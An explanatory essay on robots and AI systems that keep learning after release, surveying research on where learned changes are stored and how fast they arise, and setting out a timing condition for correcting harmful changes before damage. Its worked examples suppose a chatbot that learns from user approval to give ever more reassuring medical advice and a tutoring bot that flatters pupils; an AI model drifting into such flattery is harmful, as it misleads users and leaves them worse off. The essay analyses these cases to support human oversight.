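# How fast deployed robots and AI systems learn, and whether what they learn can be corrected in time

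## Ways a deployed system can keep learning

A robot or AI system learns online when its own experience changes its behaviour after release, while people are using it. A household robot that picks up a new way of opening jars from its owner has learned online, and so has a coding assistant that stops suggesting a library because a programmer kept deleting it. Most deployed systems don't learn this way, and behave the same until their makers release a new version. When a system does keep learning, the tests its makers ran before release apply to an earlier form of it. How much this matters depends largely on whether people can notice and undo a bad change quickly enough to prevent irreparable damage.

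### Training, release and the alternative

Jar opening is a useful example because two robotics groups worked on it in 2026. A jar-opening robot runs on a policy, a function that maps what the robot observes to what it does. *Grasp2Twist* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a robot, with two arms and three-fingered hands. Its policy takes in joint positions and a camera-based estimate of where the jar and lid are, and outputs 38 numbers that move the joints. The policy is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers stored inside it. Training adjusts these weights in gradient steps. In each step, the computer takes a batch of data, calculates which small change to each weight would improve the result, and shifts all the weights slightly in that direction.

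The data can come from practice, as in reinforcement learning (RL), where a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Xu and colleagues had 4,096 simulated copies of their robot practise at once. The reward for twisting rose with the speed of the lid, up to a cap, and stayed at zero unless one hand enclosed the jar, the other enclosed the lid and at least two fingers touched the lid. The data can also come from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing the task. Du, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning*, taught a single arm with 120 to 148 demonstrations for each kind of jar, recorded by people using a handheld gripper with an iPhone as its camera.

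When training ends, the developers save a checkpoint, a version of the weights that they can deploy or later restore. They then test and release it. Xu and colleagues moved their checkpoint from simulation to real arms without further training, and it opened six kinds of household container in 88 per cent of trials. Its weights did not change during those trials. The policy keeps only the last eight readings of the robot's joints, taken at 20 readings a second, so its record of the robot's movements goes back only 0.4 seconds. The network retains nothing about a lid that slipped a minute ago. If a manufacturer sold a thousand of these robots, they would all run the same checkpoint and form a fleet, meaning many robots or copies of a model that share data, updates or both.

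Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this life cycle "train-then-fix", in which the system learns nothing in use until its performance drops and its developers retrain it. In their formal account, a policy maps the system's summary of its past to probabilities over actions, while a learning rule maps the past to probabilities over policies. Freezing a system keeps the policy but switches off the learning rule. They argue that developers should leave the learning rule on wherever the world is too large to master in training and a reward signal is still available after release. One of their examples is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 deployed a matching algorithm that updated itself from the outcomes of its own assignments. Each assignment moved a driver and so changed the next matching problem, which no fixed training set could fully anticipate. They grant that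 some systems don't need to keep learning, such as a checkers program that has nothing left to learn because it has provably solved the game.

Their argument is mainly about performance, but continued learning can also erase earlier skills, as the jar experiments of Du and colleagues show. Their three jars have the same shape, but one lid turns counterclockwise, one turns clockwise and one lifts straight off. When the researchers trained the arm on the jars in sequence, using only the data for the newest jar, it applied the newest method too widely and lost the earlier skills almost completely, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing in well-chosen examples from the old data reduced the forgetting. Any test on the first jar before the arm trained on the others would have recorded a skill that the arm soon lost.

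### Places to store a learned change

Retraining the weights is only one way to make new behaviour last. Wherever a bad change is stored, how easily someone can correct it depends mostly on whether people can read what is stored there and whether they can delete it.

What a system learns by changing its weights is hard to inspect and hard to undo selectively. A large network has billions of weights, and each gradient step changes a great many of them by tiny amounts, so no single weight holds the new behaviour. Ten gradient steps can teach a robot model called GEN-1.5 a new task while changing its weights by less than 0.15 per cent, according to Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*. A person can't find such a change by reading the weights. The practical remedy is to restore an earlier checkpoint, which also discards everything useful the system has learned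 since.

Developers can reduce the problem by leaving the main network unchanged and putting the new skill in a small add-on module. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey of robots that keep learning after release, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) found the field moving in this direction. The module's weights are no easier to interpret than any others, but an engineer can remove the module. Removal works cleanly only if the module holds one skill. The survey describes a system called LOTUS that compares each piece of a new demonstration with the skills in its library. If the piece is similar enough to an existing skill, LOTUS uses it to refine that skill, and otherwise it creates a new one. An engineer can delete a new skill on its own, but deleting a refined skill also removes the original version unless somebody kept a copy.

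The context window is the stretch of recent input that a model reads before it produces each output. An example placed there can produce new behaviour without changing the model's weights, which is called in-context learning. A chatbot's window holds text that anyone can read, while a robot's may hold video and a record of movements that a person can play back. Clearing the window deletes the example. It is harder to predict how the model will apply the example to other situations. An owner who watches a recording of someone twisting the lid off a jar can't tell from it whether the robot will now try to twist the knob off a cupboard.

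Memory files outlast the context window. According to the reference page *Claude Code Memory*, Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, writes notes for itself from a user's corrections and preferences. The software loads these notes at the start of every conversation, along with instruction files that people write. The notes are plain text, and a user can edit or delete them at any time. This makes them the easiest kind of stored change to inspect, but the feature is on by default, and notes accumulate on the user's machine whether or not anyone reads them. Anthropic also warns that Claude treats the notes as context, not as enforced settings, so the model may not follow a written correction. Users who need to block an action are directed to a separate mechanism in the software. Some experimental systems store memories as arrays of numbers instead of sentences, which a user can delete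 but not read.

A language model that works as an agent also runs inside a program that controls when the model is called, what input it gets and which tools it may use. Some agents can rewrite parts of that program or add their own tools. These changes are ordinary source code, so a programmer can read them and, with a version history, reverse them. Until someone reverses the change, a faulty tool causes the same fault every time the agent uses it. In a robot, the equivalent is the planning software that divides "open the jar" into reaching, grasping and twisting.

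Robots can also store what they learn in a body model, which has no equivalent in software agents. The body model is the robot's description of itself, including its calibration, its geometry and the condition of its sensors and motors. A technician can read and reset a table of joint offsets, but a description that a neural network has learned from camera images is as hard to interpret as any other network. Restoring an old version can also be the wrong correction, because the body may have changed. If a finger has bent since last month, for example, last month's calibration no longer matches the hand. Nguyen and colleagues found that current safeguards largely overlook updates to the body model.

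### Two loops and three criteria

To show when these stores change, Nguyen and colleagues separate two loops. They describe a deployed humanoid by a state *s* with five parts: policy, perception, memory, planning workflow and body. In the fast loop, which takes milliseconds to seconds, the state is fixed and the robot simply acts. The jar-opening policy of Xu and colleagues runs in such a loop 20 times a second, above motor controllers that run at 200 cycles a second in the hands and 1,000 in the arms. In the slow loop, which takes hours to months, the experience *e* that the robot has gathered changes the state:

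*s*(τ+1) = *E*( *s*(τ), *e*(τ), θ(τ) )

Here τ counts the rounds of the slow loop, *E* is the update procedure and θ stands for the procedure's own settings. A still slower process may retune θ, in which case the robot also changes how it learns. The aim over the robot's whole working life is to maximise

*V* = expected value of Σ γ^τ ( *U* − *aD* − *bR* )

where *U* is the useful work done in a round, γ makes later rounds count for less, and *a* and *b* set the weight of two costs. *R* is the cost of losing earlier abilities. *D* is the cost of changing the policy or the body faster than anyone can verify the changes. Every state must also stay within a set of safe ones, and a proposed update must pass a check before it takes effect. This is a specification of what a well-behaved learner would do, and the survey found that existing systems do not explicitly guarantee that an update preserves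 safety-critical abilities.

When a robot changes only at scheduled updates, its supervisor can test it and knows when to test it again. Some recent designs lose this advantage because the robot also changes while it works. *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) froze most of a robot model but let a small set of "fast weights" take gradient steps on incoming observations during a task. Guided by one human video, the robot completed an assembly in a configuration it had not trained on in 6 of 10 trials. The policy keeps changing throughout such a run, so the slow loop has in effect moved inside the fast one. However, every run starts from the same stored values, so whatever the fast weights learned in the previous run is lost. A gradient step is therefore not enough to make a change last, nor is it necessary, since a change saved in a text file can last for months.

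Nguyen and colleagues use three criteria to separate what they call self-evolution from ordinary learning. The update must be driven by experience, meaning that it comes from the robot's own activity, data it generated or human feedback, and addresses a specific limitation. It must be persistent, changing the system and not just its momentary behaviour. It must also be autonomous, with some mechanism by which the robot itself starts to explore, reflect or reconfigure. The last criterion is the loosest, because they also recognise a "passive" self-evolution that only outside data and control can start, and they classify many of their own examples as passive.

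Online learning, as defined above, has fewer requirements. Experience in use must cause the new behaviour, but the behaviour need not last and the system need not have started the process. Persistence and autonomy still matter for correction, because persistence determines whether a bad change will go away by itself and autonomy determines whether a person had a chance to refuse it.

### Boundary cases

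A robot can adjust its posture to lift a heavier box than usual without learning online. *SplitAdapter* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adds a module to a humanoid's frozen policy. The module estimates from recent movement how much the load weighs and whether the robot is holding anything, then uses these estimates to rescale signals inside the frozen network. The robot completed the whole task of lifting, carrying and placing in 26 of 27 trials with the module and 16 of 27 without it, and the loads included one heavier than any in training. Experience in use did change the robot's behaviour, but the adjustment fades once the box is down, because the module computes the effective load by multiplying the estimated mass by the estimated probability that the robot is holding something. Nguyen and colleagues class this as inference over a frozen policy and not as continued learning, although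 they also list the system among their opening examples of self-evolving robots. The first classification is better, because the developers trained the response to weight before release, when they could test it with a set of boxes, and in use the robot only estimates the load. A jar-opening arm that grips harder when a lid is stiff is not learning online either.

Suppose an owner shows a robot a new way to open a jar, and the demonstration drops out of the context window after 30 seconds, the length of the window in Generalist AI's GEN-1.5. This counts as online learning, but it is not self-evolution in the survey's sense because the change does not persist. The weights are frozen, as they were in the box-carrying robot, but the owner can show the robot a task that no developer thought to test, and the robot could break a glass jar within those 30 seconds. Once the demonstration drops out,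 the robot returns to its earlier behaviour without anyone's help, unless the software saves the demonstration and loads it again each morning. The fast weights of Jiang and colleagues belong in the same class when a video gives them a new task, because their effect lasts for one run.

A vendor's monthly update is harder to classify. Suppose a company collects successful sessions from its users and trains the next version of its model on them. The essay *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* considers this case, with a coding assistant as its example, and argues that it is not continual learning. The update is persistent and driven by experience, but the company decides when to train and what to include. More importantly, the customer's copy stays the same all month, and the company can test each new checkpoint before shipping it. For that reason the monthly update is a repetition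 of the usual life cycle and does not count as online learning. This reasoning gets weaker as the interval between updates shrinks. Behdin and colleagues report that the code-completion tool Cursor Tab goes from deployment through data collection to the next update in one and a half to two hours. At that pace updating is part of running the service, so Cursor Tab does count as online learning. No specific number of hours or days separates the two categories, and whether a weekly update with little testing counts would be debatable.

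A robotaxi fleet that receives a software fix is an easier case. Engineers learn that the cars misjudge flooded roads, write a correction and send it to every vehicle. The change lasts, and the fleet's experience may well have prompted it, but it is a repair rather than online learning because people diagnosed the fault and wrote the remedy. It would be online learning if the cars' recorded drives automatically retrained the driving network and the result went out overnight, even over the same connection to the same cars.

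## What "corrected in time" means

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that people might understand a learning machine only after it has done its work, too late to correct it. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But he rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what its makers have put into it, and that they can therefore always step in and change its course.

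### Wiener's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act much faster than people.
2. People need time to understand how a machine performs a task, and they may still be working it out long after the machine has finished.
3. People cannot intervene usefully without that understanding, because they don't know when to act or what to change.
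4. So their criticism of the machine may arrive after the damage.

Wiener concluded that human understanding of a machine should develop in step with the machine's performance.

The article's main example of learning is an IBM checkers program. It scored each possible move by adding up features of the board, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, with a weight for each feature. Between games it used its record of past play to adjust the weights in favour of features that had gone with winning. Wiener reported that such a program could beat the person who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play. Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who wrote it, put the time at 8 or 10 hours. The program started with only the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features without their proper weights. Wiener's conclusion that these machines escape from the completely effective control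 of their makers is too strong, since Samuel could have switched the computer off at any point. But the program does show that a learned strategy can surprise even the person who wrote the code.

Three of Wiener's other cases involve no learning. In the first, a driver sees a wall and has a working brake, but the car hits the wall before braking has any effect. In the second, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have closed the plant at any time during those months, but didn't know there was a reason to. The third is the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Wiener retold. The apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns, because although he notices the flood at once, he doesn't know the spell that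 stops the broom.

### Samuel's reply

*Science* published Wiener's article in May 1960 and Samuel's reply in September. According to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel held that a machine has no will and that, barring occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He thought any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary intentions derived from those by rules the programmer specified.

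This answers Wiener's claim that machines can be original, but it doesn't refute any of the three premises. A strategy can follow strictly from the programmer's rules and still take people a very long time to work out. The short rules of checkers, for example, determine perfect play, yet Samuel calculated that a computer examining three billion choices a second would need about 10^21 centuries to explore every line of play. In that sense the programmer "puts in" perfect play along with the rules, but nobody can work out what it is. The subsidiary intentions also follow from what the programmer put in, but the machine derives them in a few hours and the programmer may not know what they are.

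Samuel's later remarks support Wiener on speed. Burck's *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) gives Samuel's explanation of why the program won. It had no information that a person couldn't have, but its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Checking that analysis by repeating it would also take a person years, which is close to Wiener's second premise. Samuel added that people would gain more control over such machines as they understood them better. Wiener could have agreed, since the dispute was over whether understanding would grow fast enough.

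Two decades later, in comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) said computers were a million times faster than the brain but still called Wiener's fears largely unjustified, because computers had contributed so much to human progress. That is a fair point about the record up to 1981, but most of those computers ran fixed programs, so the record is weak evidence about machines that learn in use.

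### Stopping a machine without understanding it

A better objection to Wiener is that stopping a machine takes much less understanding than explaining it. A parent who sees a robot arm swinging towards a child doesn't need to know why it is moving. Wiener seems to have accepted this. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he was unwilling to ride in the first trial of a car steered by light sensors unless it had a handle for taking over when the car headed for a tree. A passenger can use that handle without knowing how the steering works.

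The third premise is therefore too strong. To intervene usefully, a person needs only enough information to see that something is wrong and a working way to stop it. Wiener's article also contains this weaker premise, in a comparison with a nervous disorder called locomotor ataxia. A patient may have healthy muscles but can't stand up without signals about the position of the legs. Similarly, the factory owner has full power to stop the machines but gets no signal to do so.

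The weaker premise is still a problem for learned behaviour. Wiener discussed fail-safe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, for example by making a pump empty itself instead of bursting when it breaks. They help against dangers that engineers already understand, but very little against ones that nobody has recognised. The emergency stop on a robot is more general, because it halts whatever the robot is doing, but someone or something has to trigger it. The owner then needs to understand what happened to decide whether to restart the robot, which earlier version to restore and whether the same thing will happen again. Usually this only causes a delay, but it is more serious when the stop is itself dangerous, as it would be for a robot halfway through lifting a patient out of bed.

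With the third premise weakened in this way, Wiener's argument is that people may take longer to notice and stop a harmful change than the change takes to do damage.

### The timing condition

Four terms make the comparison exact. Onset is the moment a harmful behaviour first becomes part of what the system will do. The time to harm runs from onset to the first harm that nobody can undo. The detection delay runs from onset to the moment when a person notices or an alarm goes off, and the response time runs from then until the behaviour has stopped everywhere. Correction comes in time if

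detection delay + response time < time to harm

The time to correction has to be measured from onset, when the robot learns the harmful behaviour, rather than from when someone notices it. Suppose a household robot picks up from a careless remark on Monday that drain cleaner belongs on the shelf with the soft drinks. The owner finds the bottle there on Thursday, and within an hour moves it and deletes the robot's note. The correction took three days and an hour, which is too late if a guest poured a glass on Wednesday. Onset can come before the robot has acted on what it learned. If the household had no drain cleaner until Tuesday, the harmful behaviour would still date from Monday, and a test that evening could have found it.

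Nobody knows the time to harm in advance, so correction may come too late even if it takes much less time than the average time to harm. Suppose the owner always takes three days to find and fix such a mistake, and an accident is equally likely at any moment, with an average wait of ten days. The chance that the accident comes first is 1 − e^(−3/10), or about 26 per cent, even though the average wait is more than three times as long as the correction takes.

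Car makers already use a condition of this kind under ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The standard defines a fault-tolerant time interval, the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The 2018 edition divides the time a safety mechanism needs into a detection interval and a reaction interval, which together must fit inside the fault-tolerant interval. If a fault in a steering motor could push a car out of its lane in 100 milliseconds, a monitor that takes 40 milliseconds to detect the fault and 50 to cut the motor is just fast enough. As with onset, the interval starts at the fault, not at the warning. The standard also uses the shortest possible time to the hazard, which is a better choice for severe harms than the average used in the drain-cleaner calculation.

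The analogy has limits. Engineers can list the ways a steering motor breaks, cause each fault deliberately and time its effects. A robot that has learned a dangerous habit may have no broken part, and its makers would have to estimate how quickly a behaviour they haven't anticipated could cause harm.

Computer security has a similar rule. In *Time Based Security* (1999), Winn Schwartau proposed that a defence is good enough if it holds an intruder back for longer than it takes to detect the intrusion and react. A safe that takes half an hour to drill open is adequate if the alarm sounds within a minute and the police arrive in ten minutes. Schwartau also considered a system with no protection, which is exposed for the whole time it takes to detect and react. A robot that learns while it works is often close to having no protection, because it can act on a bad change as soon as it has learned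 it. Delays can provide some protection, for example if new behaviour has to wait for a test before the robot may use it near people.

### Speed of learning and speed of action

The timing condition does not include the speed of learning. The time to harm depends on how fast the system acts, how often it has the opportunity to do harm and who is nearby. Wiener's article does not separate the speed of learning from the speed of action, although its own examples show that they can differ. Samuel's checkers program learned to beat him in about the length of a working day, but he usually allowed it around 30 seconds a move, so it played no faster than a person. The car heading for the wall is an example of fast action without any learning.

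A robot or software system can learn quickly or slowly, and what it learns can do harm quickly or slowly, in any combination. A warehouse arm might take months of practice to learn to cut across a walkway, and then break someone's wrist in half a second. A tutoring chatbot might learn within seconds that a pupil likes praise and save a note about it, but its undeserved compliments might take most of a school year to do real damage. People would have far longer to correct the chatbot, even though it learned much faster than the arm.

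Learning speed still matters because it affects how hard the condition is to meet. When a system learns slowly, people may get a warning before onset. If the warehouse arm passes one centimetre closer to people each week, starting from 50 centimetres, it takes 30 weeks to reach a dangerous 20, and a supervisor who measures the gap once a month will see the trend. A robot that learns the 20-centimetre path from a single demonstration gets there in one step, so there is no trend to detect before onset. Slow learning does not guarantee a warning, however, because behaviour can change abruptly even while the weights change gradually.

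Faster learning also means that each review has to cover more changes. Behdin and colleagues describe the code-completion tool Cursor Tab as updating every one and a half to two hours, which would produce 84 to 112 versions a week. If one update in a thousand introduced a harmful behaviour, there would be an 8 to 11 per cent chance that at least one had done so between weekly reviews. For a tool that updated monthly, the chance would be 0.1 per cent a month. Each small update is probably safer than a large one, so the real gap may be narrower. But a weekly reviewer who found a problem would also have to work out which of about a hundred updates caused it.

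The third effect comes after the correction. If people restore an earlier version and leave the cause in place, the system can learn the same behaviour again. Samuel pointed out that the checkers program depended on one setting that only the experimenter could fix, the assumption that having more pieces than the opponent is good. With the sign of that term reversed, the program would play to lose its pieces, and with learning it would only get better at losing them. Restoring last week's weights would not help for long, because the program would return to the same bad strategy after a few more hours of play. If people keep rolling a system back without removing the cause, the share of the time it spends misbehaving is

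(detection delay + response time) / (relearning time + detection delay + response time)

If people take ten hours to notice bad behaviour and roll the system back, a system that relearns the behaviour in ten hours misbehaves half the time, while one that takes 30 days misbehaves about 1.4 per cent of the time. People may spot the problem faster when it recurs. If they don't, they need to switch learning off until they have found the cause.

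### How much harm a delay allows

The timing condition concerns the first irreversible harm. When many copies of a system share a bad behaviour, it also matters how many harms occur before the behaviour stops. A simple estimate is

expected harm before the stop = copies × actions per hour × added chance of harm per action × (detection delay + response time)

The first two factors give the number of actions all the copies take in an hour, and the third is the extra risk the new behaviour adds to each action. Multiplying the three gives the number of extra harms per hour, and the last factor is the number of hours the behaviour continues. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 household robots learns a slightly careless grip that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a glass. If each robot handles two glasses an hour and the company needs 48 hours to notice and fix the grip, the expected number of extra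 breakages is 9.6, compared with about 0.01 for a single robot.

Copies also shorten the time to harm. One robot with this grip would break an extra glass about every 5,000 hours, while the fleet breaks one every 5 hours. A correction that takes 48 hours would almost certainly come in time for one robot, but almost certainly too late for the fleet. But the fleet also produces evidence faster, so the company may notice the problem sooner.

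The estimate assumes that all copies acquire the behaviour at onset and lose it together, and that the added risk stays constant. If the behaviour spreads gradually, the estimate should use the average number of affected copies instead of the total. Harms of different severity, such as a broken glass and a broken wrist, need separate estimates.

Suppose a robot arm that moves at 1 metre per second has learned to swing through a space where people stand. If it starts a swing half a metre from someone, it will hit them in half a second. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the arm needs 10 centimetres to stop, so something has to trigger the brakes within 0.4 seconds. A policy that runs 20 times a second, like the jar-opening policy of Xu and colleagues, issues eight commands in that time. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a signal they are waiting for, and longer if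 it is unexpected. They then have to reach the stop button, so only an automatic stop is fast enough to rely on.

But the half second is only the last part of the time to harm, because the arm may have learned the habit weeks earlier. An automatic stop leaves the habit in place, so the arm will keep starting the dangerous swing. Suppose 500 such arms each start one an hour, and the automatic stop fails once in 10,000 swings. If engineers take 240 working hours to find and remove the habit, the formula gives 500 × 1 × 0.0001 × 240 = 12 expected injuries. But the arms would log about 500 emergency stops an hour. A company that read those logs and removed the habit within one eight-hour day would reduce the expected injuries to 0.4.

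A chatbot whose advice slowly worsens presents the opposite problem, because the change is too slow for people to notice. Wiener noted that difficulties arise whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. Suppose a chatbot learns from its users' approval and becomes a little more reassuring about medical symptoms every day. Across all its copies, it has 10,000 conversations about symptoms an hour, or 240,000 a day. The added chance that a user puts off seeing a doctor and comes to serious harm starts at zero and rises by one in ten million each day. After 30 days it is three in a million, and no single answer looks alarming.

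Because the risk rises steadily, the formula uses its average over the period, 1.5 in a million. Over 30 days and 7.2 million conversations, that gives 10.8 expected cases of serious harm. Over 60 days, both the average risk and the number of conversations double, so the total quadruples to about 43. Onset here is the day the risk first rises above zero, although in practice the company would have to decide how much worse the advice must get before it counts as harmful. Detecting the decline sooner would help much more than responding faster. If the 30 days include one day for switching the chatbot off, cutting that day to a minute would prevent less than one case, while noticing the decline two weeks sooner would prevent about eight.

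## How fast robots learn new behaviour

How much warning people get before onset depends partly on how long a robot takes to learn. Published learning times now range from a few seconds for a robot that copies one short recording to a working day for 96 robots that practise together.

A reported learning time of fifteen minutes may count only the time the robot spent moving, and leave out the pauses to put objects back or the demonstrations recorded beforehand. The length of the whole session matters most to a supervisor who hopes to step in before the new behaviour starts, because that is how long they have to notice what the robot is learning. The preparation matters because it limits who can teach the robot. A household can supply a ten-second demonstration but not hundreds of hours of recordings.

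### Seconds: copying one demonstration

Some robots could adjust to new conditions in under a second well before they could learn new tasks that fast. In *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation, 2021), Kumar, Fu and colleagues used simulation to train one network to make a four-legged robot walk and a second to estimate conditions such as friction and load from the last half second of movement. The real robot then coped with sand, mud and extra weight. This was not online learning, and neither was the box-carrying humanoid's adjustment to a heavy load.

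The GEN-1.5 model, which Generalist AI released in August 2026, can attempt a task it was not trained for after one demonstration, without any change to its weights. A person performs the task once with a pair of handheld grippers, which record video and hand movements. An operator then drags the recording, which lasts 3 to 12 seconds, into the model's context window. The model uses the recording and the robot's current sensor readings, which fill the rest of the window, to produce 100 movement commands a second. Generalist AI did not train the model to learn this way and is not certain why it works. One of its hypotheses is that physical work is full of repeated cycles, and that the model learned to detect and extend them.

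The robot succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts on average across ten tasks, including unzipping a pouch, opening a jar and taking money out of a wallet. But a robot that completes a dangerous action in six out of ten attempts has in practice learned it, so dangerous behaviour can begin long before a robot is reliable enough for most useful work.

Demonstrations made without the special grippers can also work. For some tasks, the robot could learn from a recording made in a simulator, although the model had never trained on simulated data. In some cases a person did the task with bare hands in front of the robot's cameras, and the robot copied it straight afterwards. A robot might therefore pick up an action from someone who didn't mean to teach it, but Generalist AI does not report testing this.

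Operators can also combine demonstrations. When they put separate recordings of unzipping the pouch and taking out the money into the window, the robot did both in order and supplied the movements in between by itself. A company that approved each recording individually would therefore not have approved everything the robot could do by combining them.

### Minutes: a few gradient steps

Generalist AI got better results by changing the model's weights. For each task, it recorded about 50 six-second demonstrations, five minutes in total, and trained the model on them for ten gradient steps. Average success rose to 83 per cent. With a single gradient step on one minute of data, the robot succeeded in 66.5 per cent of attempts at a task held out from training. Earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of steps to learn a new task. Generalist AI doesn't report how long the computation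 took, but with so few steps, recording the demonstrations may well take longer than training on them.

For some tasks, putting one demonstration in the context window worked better than updating the weights with one to five gradient steps on the same demonstration. Updating the weights also makes a mistake harder to undo.

With both methods, the robot can do things its teacher never showed it. After five minutes of demonstrations of how to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, the robot also swept with a banana, and when it had a dustpan it scooped the block up and tipped it in. Another version of the model was trained for one gradient step on recordings of a block going into an open bowl. When a sheet of paper covered the bowl, the robot removed the paper, put the block in and sometimes put the paper back. Generalist AI found that this kind of improvisation is stronger with fewer gradient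 steps, presumably because a lightly adapted model stays closer to the wide range of behaviour it learned in pretraining, the long initial training on general data.

Improvisation makes the robot more useful, and harder to check. Taking paper off a bowl is harmless, but the same robot might remove a lid that someone had put on a pan to stop hot oil from spitting. When a robot needs less data to learn, its supervisor can infer less from that data about what it will do.

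### Tens of minutes: practice with a person at hand

A robot that practises can learn things nobody is able to demonstrate, and it doesn't always need a person's help. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), Smith, Kostrikov and Levine had a four-legged robot learn to walk from scratch in about 20 minutes, without any simulation. Learning by practice is harder for robot arms, because an arm that moves at random will almost never push a plug into a socket, so it gets no reward to learn from. HIL-SERL (2024), a system by Luo, Xu and colleagues, dealt with this by letting a person take over during practice. It reached nearly perfect success on a range of precise tasks within 1 to 2.5 hours each.

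This kind of reinforcement learning works as follows:

1. A person records a few demonstrations, and the computer stores them.
2. The robot attempts the task. A network called the actor chooses each movement.
3. If the attempt is going wrong, the person takes the controls, and the computer stores the correction too.
4. At the end, a person or an image classifier marks the attempt as a success, worth a reward of 1, or a failure, worth 0.
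5. A second network, the critic, learns from all the stored data to predict how much reward each movement will lead to. The computer adjusts the actor towards movements that the critic rates highly.

The critic has to work out which movements deserve credit for a success that comes many seconds later. In its simplest form, it trains towards the target

*y* = *r* + γ *Q*(next situation, next movement)

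where *r* is the reward received now, *Q* is the critic's own prediction and γ is slightly less than 1. At first only the last movement before a success gets a high prediction, then the one before it, and so on backwards. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CIDER*, used γ = 0.96 and ten movements a second. A movement made five seconds before success is then worth 0.96^50, or about 13 per cent of the reward. The signal gets fainter the longer the task takes, which is one reason why most of these experiments use short tasks.

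Li and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, used this method to teach one robot six tasks in a row. The tasks included plugging in a connector, closing a phone box, hanging a packaged toothbrush on a hook and seating a chip tray in a slot with about two millimetres to spare. No attempt lasted longer than 20 seconds. Each task took 10 to 20 minutes of practice, starting from 15 demonstrations.

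Their main aim was to prevent the catastrophic forgetting that affected the jar-opening arm of Du and colleagues. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the current policy as a "teacher" and saved what it would do in situations recorded during the earlier tasks. Training then alternated between two kinds of update. One improved the new task, and the other pulled the policy back towards the teacher's saved answers by reducing

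*L* = average over earlier tasks of KL( current policy ‖ teacher )

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' probabilities over movements differ and is zero when they are identical. After learning the sixth task, the robot succeeded in all 100 trials of each of the six tasks. With every other method in the comparison, including ordinary continued practice and practice mixed with old data, the robot forgot at least one task.

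Each frozen teacher is a checkpoint, so an engineer correcting a fault could go back to the policy as it was before any given task. But the method preserves whatever the teacher does, including its faults. If the robot had learned to drag a cable across the operator's hand during the second task, the training would rehearse that habit through the next four. The method also protects behaviour only in the situations in the archive. If a robot normally pauses when a hand comes near, but no stored situation contains a hand, nothing in the method directly stops the robot from losing that habit. Li and colleagues measured whether the robot completed its tasks but did not test for safety behaviour of this kind.

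### Hours: practising the hardest part of a task

The policy in CIDER is a small network that can do only its six tasks. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements and can attempt a wide range of tasks, but it is a much larger network, too large to retrain between attempts. In *RL Token* (2026), Xu, Springenberg and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence instead froze the large model and trained a small actor and critic on top of it.

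The researchers began with 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations for each task, recorded by people operating the robot remotely. They used these to adapt the large model and to train an encoder, which compresses the model's internal description of the scene into a short list of numbers called the "RL token". A decoder has to reconstruct the full description from the token, so the token must keep most of the information. The researchers then froze both the large model and the encoder.

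During practice, the large model proposes the next movements and the small actor edits them. The actor trains to minimise

−*Q*(*x*, *a*) + β ‖*a* − *ã*‖²

where *x* is the token together with the robot's own position, *a* is the actor's choice, *ã* is the large model's proposal and β sets the penalty for departing from it. The actor therefore leaves the proposal alone unless the critic expects a clear improvement. Because the actor and critic are so small, the computer can update them hundreds of times a second on the robot itself.

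People still do much of the work. An operator decides when to hand over from the large model to the actor, marks each success and can take the controls. The actor practises only the most delicate part of the task, which lasts 5 to 20 seconds. Across four tasks, *RL Token* reports 400 to 1,000 attempts per task and between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data. The 15 minutes of data came from plugging in an Ethernet cable. That session took two hours in total because of resets and other overhead, according to Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026).

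The Ethernet policy became faster than its teachers. It completed the insertion in a median of 66 control steps, or 1.3 seconds, compared with 146 steps for the human operators and 228 for the large model alone. On a harder task, driving a tiny screw, success rose from 20 to 65 per cent. The researchers also tried HIL-SERL on the Ethernet task, but it failed. Their robot makes 50 movements a second instead of the 10 that HIL-SERL was built for, so the algorithm had to propagate the reward back through hundreds of steps. The new actor chooses ten movements at a time, so it makes a tenth as many decisions.

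The robot also developed a technique that no demonstration had shown. When the connector didn't go in at the first push, the robot kept pressing and wiggled the plug until it went in. This was a good solution, but it appeared within 15 minutes of practice, despite a penalty for straying from the large model's proposals. A supervisor who had studied every demonstration would not have predicted it.

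### A working day: fleets that share one policy

Many robots practising at once can gather weeks of experience in a few hours. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) connected 16 two-armed AgiBot robots to one learner. Four robots restocked grocery shelves, freezers and coolers. The other twelve worked in groups of three on longer tasks of 3 to 5 minutes: brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes.

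The shared policy first trained on 652.5 hours of stored data. About half of this was successful demonstrations, and the rest was earlier attempts by robots and recordings in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. Once the robots started work, each one uploaded every attempt, with any human corrections, and the learner trained on an even mix of old and new data. It sent a new version of the policy to the whole fleet after every 50 training steps. In a profiled eight-hour run, an attempt took a median of 41 seconds to reach the learner, and a new policy took a median of 38 seconds to reach a robot, so a faulty update would spread just as fast.

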